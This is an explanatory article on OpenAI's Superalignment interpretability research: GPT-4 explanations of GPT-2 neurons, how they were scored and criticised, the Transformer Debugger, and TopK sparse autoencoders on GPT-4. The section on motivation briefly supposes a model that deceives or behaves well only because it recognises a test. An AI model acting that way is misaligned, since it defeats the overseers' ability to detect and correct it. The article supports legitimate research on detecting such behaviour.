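# OpenAI's Superalignment interpretability research, 2023 to 2024

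## The team and the problem it worked on

Superalignment was a research team that OpenAI ran from July 2023 to May 2024 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. A small group inside the team worked on interpretability, trying to understand what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings as well as its answers. The group's research spanned thirteen months, beginning before the team existed and ending with a paper published after OpenAI had dissolved it. The researchers first had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, describe single units inside the older GPT-2. They later used sparse autoencoders, a second kind of network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that people may find easier to name.

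### A sentence inside a language model

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The river burst its" first cuts it into tokens, the chunks of text it works with, which here are the four words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream.

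A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, so it can bring the fact that a river came earlier to the token "its". The MLP works on each token separately, and its units are the neurons. A neuron takes in the vector at one token and produces a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that number and adds the product to the residual stream.

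A hypothetical neuron in a middle layer might respond to flooding. Its activation would be near zero on "The", so it would add almost nothing to the total. On "its", after attention has brought in information about the river and the bursting, the activation might be 4. The neuron would then add four times its vector to the total, shifting it toward words associated with floods. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "banks" should get a high probability.

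Engineers write the procedure that trains the network, but the training sets the numbers, so nobody designs such a neuron. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts neural networks with cars, which engineers can assess from the specifications of their parts. A trained network comes with no list of parts, though neurons are the obvious candidates. OpenAI had already visualized every significant neuron in several vision networks and published the results in a collection called *Microscope*. Two of its contributors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, later worked on the language models.

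### Neurons with more than one job

Many neurons respond to things with no evident connection. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic. If the flood neuron above also responded to cooking instructions and closing brackets, an observer would learn little from a high activation, and the label "flooding" would often be wrong. The problem seemed widespread. In later work on training simpler networks, OpenAI still described most neurons as seeming "to perform many distinct functions".

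The leading explanation was superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features, meaning patterns of activity that each stand for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. This works because few features are present at any one time. On this account, a neuron responds to unrelated concepts because many features share it.

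The same researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A feature stored this way is also useful only to the extent that its value can still be read back despite interference from the others, a practical condition that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, treats as central to the subject.

Some researchers now dispute superposition, including Cammarata, who helped start the OpenAI research. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence and that ordinary architectural problems explained most of the mess in InceptionV1. Under this interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*.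 In the same coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch.

Some measurements support the new view. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, so there are more neurons to interpret even if each one is understandable.

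In 2023, the OpenAI researchers accepted that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. After their first paper, they looked for a way to work around this.

### How a sparse autoencoder is meant to help

If superposition is right, the residual stream contains all the features mixed together, and the task is to separate them without knowing beforehand what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that does this. It takes in the vector at one token and must reconstruct it after passing it through a much wider layer of units called latents, only a few of which may be active on any one token. In one comparison on GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used 131,072 latents for a vector of 768 numbers.

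Because only a few latents can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs the vector best by learning patterns that recur across a great deal of text and picking out the ones present at this token. If all the latents could be active, it could copy the vector in any number of meaningless ways. On "its", one would hope to find a latent for rivers, another for things giving way under pressure, and perhaps one for possessive pronouns.

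That hope rests on the idea that concepts are themselves sparse. Very little of what a model may know about is relevant to a given sentence, whereas nearly all of its raw activations are non-zero on every input. Training uses no labels and does not directly reward latents that people can understand, but OpenAI reported that the features tend to match human concepts anyway. This match is not guaranteed. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

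The technique predates OpenAI's work on it. Vision researchers were learning sparse codes from images in the 1990s, and in autumn 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, published sparse autoencoders for small language models. OpenAI's group mainly scaled up the technique, and also added ways to measure the quality of the latents.

### Why an alignment team wanted to look inside

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that this method relies on human supervision, which would not be reliable once AI systems were much smarter than people.

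A model can also reach a good answer through a bad process. When OpenAI announced its work on neurons, it gave biased heuristics and deception as examples of things that might be hard to detect from a model's outputs. A model that sorts job applications could produce a sensible-looking shortlist while relying on the applicants' names. A model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test gives the same answers as one that would behave well anyway, so any difference visible during the test would be in the activations.

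Until then people had mostly inspected neurons by hand. That was slow even for GPT-2, whose largest version has 307,200 of them, and hopeless for networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. Using GPT-4 instead fit OpenAI's broader plan to automate alignment research, and OpenAI expected the explanations to improve as its models did. Superalignment's stated goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align still stronger systems. To check that researcher first, OpenAI proposed to search automatically for problematic behavior and to use automated interpretability to search for "problematic internals". It also proposed to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its techniques caught them.

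The plan had critics from the first day. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate quoted in the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, thought it was fundamentally flawed because a human-level AI could run amok before anyone had compelled it to solve safety problems. Capelouto (2023), in *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’*, cited the ethicist Mhairi Aitken, who thought talk of superintelligence distracts from regulating the systems already in use. If anything, Leahy's objection makes interpretability more important to the plan, since reading a model's internals was one of the few proposed ways of catching such a system early. But OpenAI's May 2023 announcement conceded that there was "a long way to go" before the techniques could reveal something like dishonesty.

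### The people and the dates

OpenAI's earlier Alignment team published the first paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues), on 9 May 2023. Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. William Saunders worked out the first method for scoring the explanations and led the project with Jeffrey Wu.

OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it together. The company gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Members of the Alignment team and people from elsewhere in the company joined.

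In December 2023 the interpretability group released its first sparse autoencoders, for GPT-2 small. Saunders, who managed four people working on features in language models, resigned on 15 February 2024. In March the group released Transformer Debugger, a tool for tracing which parts of a small model produce a particular output.

The team lasted two more months. Sutskever and Leike both announced on Tuesday 14 May that they were leaving, as Fortune (2024) reported the next morning. Leike's last day was 16 May, according to a post quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. On 17 May, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and news broke that the team had been dissolved. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams and had begun doing so weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI's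 long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Half a dozen sources said that the team had never received close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One added that nobody had settled how to calculate the figure. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had publicly complained about the same shortage, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The interpretability group did get enough computing power to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

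The last paper focused on that autoencoder. Gao and colleagues published it on 6 June 2024, about three weeks after the team ended. They still described the project as the work of the "Superalignment Interpretability team", and they thanked David Farhi for supporting it after Sutskever and Leike had left. Willison (2024) noticed that Sutskever and Leike were among the paper's nine authors. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting.

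Leo Gao, Wu and Henk Tillman worked on all three of the main projects, and five colleagues connect them further.

| | Neuron explanations, May 2023 | Transformer Debugger, March 2024 | GPT-4 autoencoder paper, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | author | contributor | author |
| Jeffrey Wu | author, project co-lead | contributor | author, managed the core researchers |
| Henk Tillman | author | contributor | author |
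| Tom Dupré la Tour | – | contributor | author |
| Dan Mossing | author | contributor | thanked for discussions |
| Steven Bills | author | contributor | thanked for discussions |
| William Saunders | author, project co-lead | contributor | thanked for discussions and an early visualizer |
| Nick Cammarata | author | contributor | – |

The group broke up soon after the last paper. Fortune (2024) listed Wu and Bills among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by late August 2024.

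## Explaining neurons with GPT-4, and the Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's May 2023 method uses GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in a subject model, GPT-2 XL, which is the largest GPT-2 and has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 first acts as the explainer and writes a short description of a neuron. It then acts as the simulator and predicts the neuron's activations from that description alone. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores.

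### From activations to a score

Leo Gao found a neuron that responds to "stop" when it follows a word such as "don't" or "won't". Bills and colleagues call it the "don't stop" neuron.

To describe a neuron like this one, OpenAI first ran text from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every activation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reused OpenAI's code, gives the amount as 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. OpenAI then put the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations into a prompt for GPT-4, listing each token with a number from 0 to 10. For the "don't stop" neuron, the list would have high numbers beside "stop" and zeros nearly everywhere else. The prompt also included a few solved examples, and GPT-4 had to add a short description of the new neuron. An easy answer would be "the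 word 'stop'", since every excerpt contains it.

In the second step, GPT-4 received the description and other excerpts without the activations, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. OpenAI calculated each estimate by averaging the eleven possible values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave each one, so a token that might or might not activate the neuron could get a 4.6.

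The last step computes the score, which is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale, so it does not matter that the neuron's real activations have a different range from the estimates' 0 to 10.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may not activate a given neuron at all. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on top-and-random scoring, which used five excerpts containing some of the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. With this method, a description of a polysemantic neuron could score well by covering only what the neuron responds to most strongly.

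### A more direct test

A description might predict a neuron's activations and still miss what the neuron contributes to the model's output. OpenAI's ablation score checks this by running GPT-2 XL with the simulated activations in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x))]}$$

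Here *m(x)* is the model's normal predictions on a text *x*, *n* is the neuron's activation, *s(x)* is the simulated activations and *μ* is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. The top of the fraction measures how much the model's predictions change when the simulated activations replace the real ones. The bottom measures how much they change when the neuron is fixed at its average, which uses no information about when it is active. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 means that the description was no more useful than the average.

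Ablation scoring took too much compute to apply widely. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and used it for most of the work. It also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, because GPT-4 might have been writing descriptions that helped another copy of GPT-4 but didn't make sense to people.

### What the neurons scored

OpenAI produced explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and the vast majority scored poorly. It reported that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which it interpreted as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covered most of the neuron's strongest activity. Even these were mostly "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. When they reran OpenAI's prompt on randomly chosen neurons, using a weaker model as the simulator, the average score was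 only 0.12.

Some of the low scores came from GPT-4's limitations. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and were better at simulating neurons. OpenAI could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, checking how the neuron responded to them, and having GPT-4 revise its explanation. Training the subject model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, also raised scores.

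The trends with model size were a problem for a plan that counted on future models to explain other large models. Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, but they fell steeply as the subject model grew. They were also lower in later layers. OpenAI suspected the two declines were connected, since larger models have more of the late layers that are hard to explain.

The researchers found some unusual neurons, including one that responded when a pattern in the text broke and others that responded to similes. Dan Mossing found the simile neurons by looking for activity that the average activation for each token could not account for. GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting neurons.

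Gao also searched for directions that would be easier to explain than single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, and its activation is the weighted sum of their activations. The search started from a random direction. GPT-4 wrote a description of it and simulated its activations. An optimizer then adjusted the weights to bring the direction's real activations closer to the simulated ones, which were held fixed. GPT-4 described the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeated.

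In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. The comparison is biased toward the directions because the search optimized the same score used to evaluate them. Still, the result suggested that the layer held patterns that GPT-4 could describe but that did not correspond to single neurons, which is also the premise behind sparse autoencoders.

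In May 2023, some readers on AI safety forums welcomed the project as a sign that OpenAI was serious about alignment, while others noted that the approach had mostly not worked so far. A commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* asked whether explaining GPT-4 would require GPT-6.

### Testing the best explanations

A description that is too broad can still score well. For example, "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the "don't stop" neuron, which ignores bus stops and stop signs. Suppose that each of the five top excerpts contains "don't stop" once, that the neuron is either fully active or silent, and that the random excerpts do not contain "stop". The simulator then predicts every activation correctly, and the description scores a perfect 1. If one of the random excerpts mentions a bus stop, the simulator makes one mistake in 640 tokens, and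 the score is still about 0.91.

Random excerpts are also unlikely to reveal such a mistake. If one excerpt in 200 contains an ordinary "stop", five random excerpts will include one only about 2.5% of the time. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument with a hypothetical neuron that responds to "2000" but not to "2001", then measures how often the problem arises in practice.

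The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in OpenAI's data with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

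The neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions (precision), and 50% of what activated them fitted the descriptions (recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. A neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence, but did respond to something in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group of high scorers, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with a higher F1.

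The descriptions clearly contain information, since random pairings did much worse. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's claim in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had said only that the descriptions covered the strongest activity. But the descriptions tested were about the best 0.5% of all the explanations, and someone using them to decide which neurons to edit would still be wrong very often.

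Huang and colleagues also checked whether the neurons affected GPT-2 XL's answers as their explanations implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation with the value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers swapped the activations of groups of neurons in this way on tasks such as converting miles to kilometers, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. The concepts in these tasks covered about 80,000 of the explanations.

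Choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better on every task, so useful neurons existed but the explanations did not identify them. The researchers found no task where changing one neuron was enough to change the answer, which is evidence against relying on single neurons as much as against GPT-4's descriptions of them.

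The explanations were also often ambiguous. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and an explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta is included. Huang and colleagues suggested that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language.

OpenAI had already acknowledged several of these limits in its announcement. It noted that a neuron might be too complicated for a short description, or might represent a concept that people have no word for. The method also describes only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects. A neuron that activates on periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the description would be the same in either case. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes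 a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

### Cheaper scores and better descriptions

The first attempts to improve the method changed the prompt. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of numbers with ordinary text followed by the most active tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score for random neurons from 0.10 to 0.12. With GPT-4, the new format made no significant difference.

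In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, introduced two other ways to score descriptions. In the detection test, a model reads whole passages and uses the description to pick out the ones that should activate a unit. In the fuzzing test, the model judges whether the words marked in each passage are the right ones. Both tasks are much easier than simulation, which requires predicting a number for every token. Detection needed 725 prompt tokens for five passages, while simulation needed about 24,000. EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

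The cheaper scores agreed fairly well with simulation, with a correlation of 0.61, but they did not solve the "stop" problem. EleutherAI acknowledged that its tests were still biased toward broad descriptions, because random passages are rarely close enough to the concept to reveal an error. When it had a model write new sentences to fit a description, a significant fraction of the descriptions produced sentences that did not activate the feature at all. Descriptions written from passages across the whole range of a feature's activity held up better on weaker activations than descriptions written from only the passages that activated it most strongly.

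EleutherAI also found a case similar to OpenAI's example of the periods. One feature in a small model was active on assorted function words and punctuation, with no pattern that the explainer could find. But its effect on the output was clear: it made words such as "she" and "her" more likely.

Transluce, an interpretability lab, kept using simulation but trained a small model specifically to predict activations (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). This made simulation efficient enough to generate 25 descriptions for each neuron and keep the best. Generating many was useful because their quality varied widely. In one set of five descriptions of the same neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86.

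Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for about $0.046 each, or about $21,000 in total. The descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those written by a human expert. OpenAI had found the reverse, that people did better, but Choi and colleagues' method uses the same kind of score to pick its descriptions, and a person writing one has no such help. They still worked from the strongest activations, and reported that a model's behavior sometimes depends on weaker ones.

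Other researchers have moved toward systems that run their own experiments, which was OpenAI's stated long-term aim. MAIA, an MIT system for vision models, generates or edits images, observes how a neuron responds, and uses the result to plan its next test. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the work of explaining polysemantic neurons in language models among several AI agents, the first of which proposes broad descriptions based on the texts that activate the neuron most. These methods have become more relevant again as some researchers return to neurons as the unit of study.

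*Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2026, says it is still unclear how reliable automated explanations are and which method is the most accurate. Asking people to judge the explanations does not settle this, because most such studies show the judges only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. A judge who sees only "don't stop" and "won't stop" would accept the explanation "the word 'stop'", even if the neuron does not respond to "stop" without a negation before it.

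### The data and code

OpenAI released the explanations and scores for every neuron, a website for browsing them called Neuron Viewer, and its code. The data included each neuron's strongest activations, samples from the rest of its range, and the earlier and later neurons it connected to most strongly. The release also contained 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known correct description, for testing explainers.

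The data was easier to use than the code. One forum user complained that the demonstration notebooks did not work at all and that the code relied on stored activations and could not compute them for another model. A more basic obstacle to repeating the experiments was that simulation needs the probabilities a model gives each number, which Lee and colleagues could not get for GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface. They had to use a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator instead.

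The method is still used on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models. Its founder, Johnny Lin, adapted OpenAI's code to work with newer explainers, and visitors now mostly apply it to the features of sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, named after OpenAI's prompt format, shows how much an explanation can depend on the explainer. For the same feature in Google's Gemma 2B, GPT-4o mini's explanation was "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o's was "names of places or locations".

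### The Transformer Debugger

In March 2024, the group released a tool that dealt with one of the gaps in its first method, the silence about what a neuron does to the output. A user of the Transformer Debugger starts from something the model has done and looks for the parts responsible. Mossing, Bills and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Debugger*, give two typical questions: why the model outputs token A instead of token B, and why a certain attention head attends to a certain token. (Heads are the separate units of an attention layer.)

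OpenAI's demonstration videos use a well-studied example in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to 26 attention heads that work together as a circuit. Some of these heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name into the prediction.

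A user would enter the sentence and choose "Mary" and "John" as the two tokens to compare. The tool then lists the components that contribute most to the model's choice between them, which can be neurons, attention heads or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Starlog's *Inside Transformer Debugger*, a third-party article, describes the ranking as gradient-based. A gradient estimates how much a small change in each component would shift the prediction, and one calculation covers all the components. Each entry includes an automatically written explanation and the texts on which the component is most active.

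The ranking is only an estimate, so the user can test it by switching off a name mover, running the sentence again and seeing whether "Mary" becomes less likely relative to "John". If the head matters, the user can find out why it attends to "Mary" by following the connections back to the components that supply it with information. The tool runs on a web page and requires no code. Jan Leike, quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* (2024), called it a quick and easy way "to discover circuits manually".

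The debugger's written explanations come from the same kind of automated process as the 2023 explanations and can be wrong in the same ways. However, a user can check whether a component affects the behavior being studied, which the 2023 data did not allow. The name-mover example shows that the tool can retrace a circuit researchers had already found by other means. It is weaker evidence that someone could find an unknown circuit, because they would have to judge from the tool's output alone when the search was complete.

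OpenAI built the Transformer Debugger for small language models, and the released code runs GPT-2 models and the autoencoders trained on them. Neuronpedia applies the debugger's method for describing attention heads to newer models on its *oai_attention-head* page. OpenAI soon stopped developing the public version. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the code in spring 2025, the last change was dated 4 June 2024.

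## Training sparse autoencoders on GPT-4

The autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 combined two older ideas. The first was the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed in 2013 and which fixes the number of latents that may be active at once. The second was applying sparse autoencoders to language models. In autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic's Bricken and colleagues did this with small models and found latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. Both groups kept the latents sparse with a penalty instead of a fixed number. OpenAI's first autoencoders also used a penalty, but OpenAI switched to Makhzani and Frey's method for GPT-4.

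### The first release

In December 2023 OpenAI published a pair of autoencoders for each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. One took in the activations of the layer's 3,072 neurons, and the other the 768 numbers those neurons together add to the residual stream. *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, the notes that came with the code, reports that each autoencoder has 32,768 latents and was trained on about 64 million tokens of text.

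In *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (2024), Johnny Lin put the latents on Neuronpedia and compared them with the model's neurons. Lin first looked for a latent for the color red. Searching for "red" turned up one that responded to those letters, even in the middle of "Credentials". Searching for "My favorite color is red" turned up a better one in an early layer. Its strongest activations were all on red as a color, and it responded more weakly to "crimson". The closest neurons mostly responded to colors in general.

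Lin then ran a sentence about the *Odyssey* through the model and checked whether the most active units were responding to the words they usually respond to. All of the top 25 latents passed, compared with four of the top 25 neurons. But 22 of those latents came from the first layer, where a unit that only recognizes a particular word will pass. When Lin took the top 25 from each layer separately, the number of latents that passed fell from 25 in the first layer to 7 in the last, and in some middle layers nearly as many neurons passed.

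This was one person's informal test on one sentence, and it had the same problem with strongest activations as the neuron explanations. GPT-4 described one latent as about love because all 20 of its stored examples contained the word "love". The latent stopped activating when Lin changed "love" to "like", but it did activate on "hate".

### Why the penalty distorts activations

The standard design turns a vector *x* into latent activations *z*, and turns those into a reconstruction *x̂*:

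$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub>, which sets the direction it responds to, and a column in the decoder matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the two *b* terms are constants that training adjusts. Training minimizes

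$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by a chosen number *λ*. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0, but that number changes in jumps, so training cannot use it to determine which way to adjust the weights. They penalize the sum of the activations instead because it changes smoothly.

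The substitute penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose *x* lies exactly 4 units along one latent's direction and the constants are zero. The correct activation is 4, but with *λ* = 1, training minimizes (4 − *z*)² + *z*, which is lowest at *z* = 3.5. In this simple case, the penalty lowers each activation by *λ*/2, or to zero if the correct activation is smaller than that.

Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage in trained autoencoders by keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. For autoencoders with the L1 penalty, these values tended to be higher than the ones the encoder had produced.

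### Keeping the k largest latents

Gabriel Goh suggested dropping the penalty and using Makhzani and Frey's rule, TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

The decoder stays the same. As a toy example, take an autoencoder with six latents and *k* = 2, applied to the vector at "its" in "The river burst its":

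| Hypothetical latent | Value from the encoder | After ReLU | After TopK, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rivers | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| giving way under pressure | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| possessive pronouns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| money | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| closing brackets | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| cooking | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.1 times the "rivers" direction plus 1.7 times the "giving way" direction, plus the constant *b*<sub>pre</sub>. The loss has no term that favors smaller activations, so they do not shrink. When Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better activation values on TopK autoencoders, the corrections were smaller and went in both directions about equally. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly, whereas with the penalty they have to try several values of *λ* and see how many latents each one leaves active.

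### Latents that stop activating

A latent that is never among the *k* largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training does not update it and it can stay inactive permanently. OpenAI counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the roughly two million latents died in a test on GPT-2 small. Dead latents waste computation and make the reconstruction substantially worse.

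OpenAI combined two remedies, the first of which was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then initially responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction, so a latent that activates early in training is likely to be useful. The two matrices can diverge as training continues.

The other remedy, AuxK, gives dead latents a task of their own. After the main reconstruction, an error *e* = *x* − *x̂* remains. The method takes the dead latents with the largest values on that token, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate *ê* of the error. It then adds a small extra term to the loss:

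$$\mathcal{L} + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

An auxiliary loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, and it adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. Anthropic had used a similar technique called ghost grads, and it arrived at the same encoder initialization at about the same time as OpenAI.

With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest autoencoder were dead, which left about 15 million alive. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published about two weeks before OpenAI's paper, described autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

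Gao and colleagues also trained smaller autoencoders with the L1 penalty, using other methods to keep latents alive. These had no more dead latents than the TopK ones, so the difference should not be credited to TopK itself. A latent counts as live if it activates just once in 10 million tokens, so a live latent is not necessarily meaningful.

### The GPT-4 run

The group trained its autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same architecture, using a layer five-sixths of the way through each model. A layer that late should contain many features without specializing in predicting the next token, as the very last layers do. The researchers used 64-token pieces of text, which they acknowledged might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

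The 16-million-latent autoencoder was trained on 40 billion tokens, about 600 times as many as each of the December 2023 autoencoders. OpenAI had to split it 512 ways to fit it on the hardware. The group also wrote code that skips the latents set to zero, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient. The researchers still lacked the computing power to train until the error stopped falling, so they left this autoencoder out of the series they used to study how error depends on size.

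### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues reported error as normalized MSE, the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average vector. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than predicting the average. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that relate this error to the resources used.

The first law gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation *C*, expressed as a fraction of what it took to pretrain GPT-4:

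$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

An autoencoder trained with a ten-millionth of GPT-4's computation should reach an error of about 0.31, and one trained with a hundred times as much should reach about 0.24. The researchers called comparing autoencoders by their error "arguably unprincipled" because they wanted good latents, and an autoencoder with more latents to choose from can reach a lower error more easily, even if its latents are no better.

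The researchers also trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this takes grows roughly as *n*<sup>0.65</sup>, where *n* is the number of latents. That pattern cannot continue forever, because each latent would have less and less text to learn from.

The third law predicts the final error from both the number of latents and the number that may be active:

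$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

With *k* = 32, this simplifies to about 1.49 *n*<sup>−0.163</sup> + 0.20. Increasing the number of latents, *n*, from 131,072 to 1,048,576 lowers the first term from 0.22 to 0.16 and the total from 0.42 to 0.36. This takes about thirty times as much computation, because eight times as many latents need about four times as many tokens, and each token takes roughly eight times as much computation to process.

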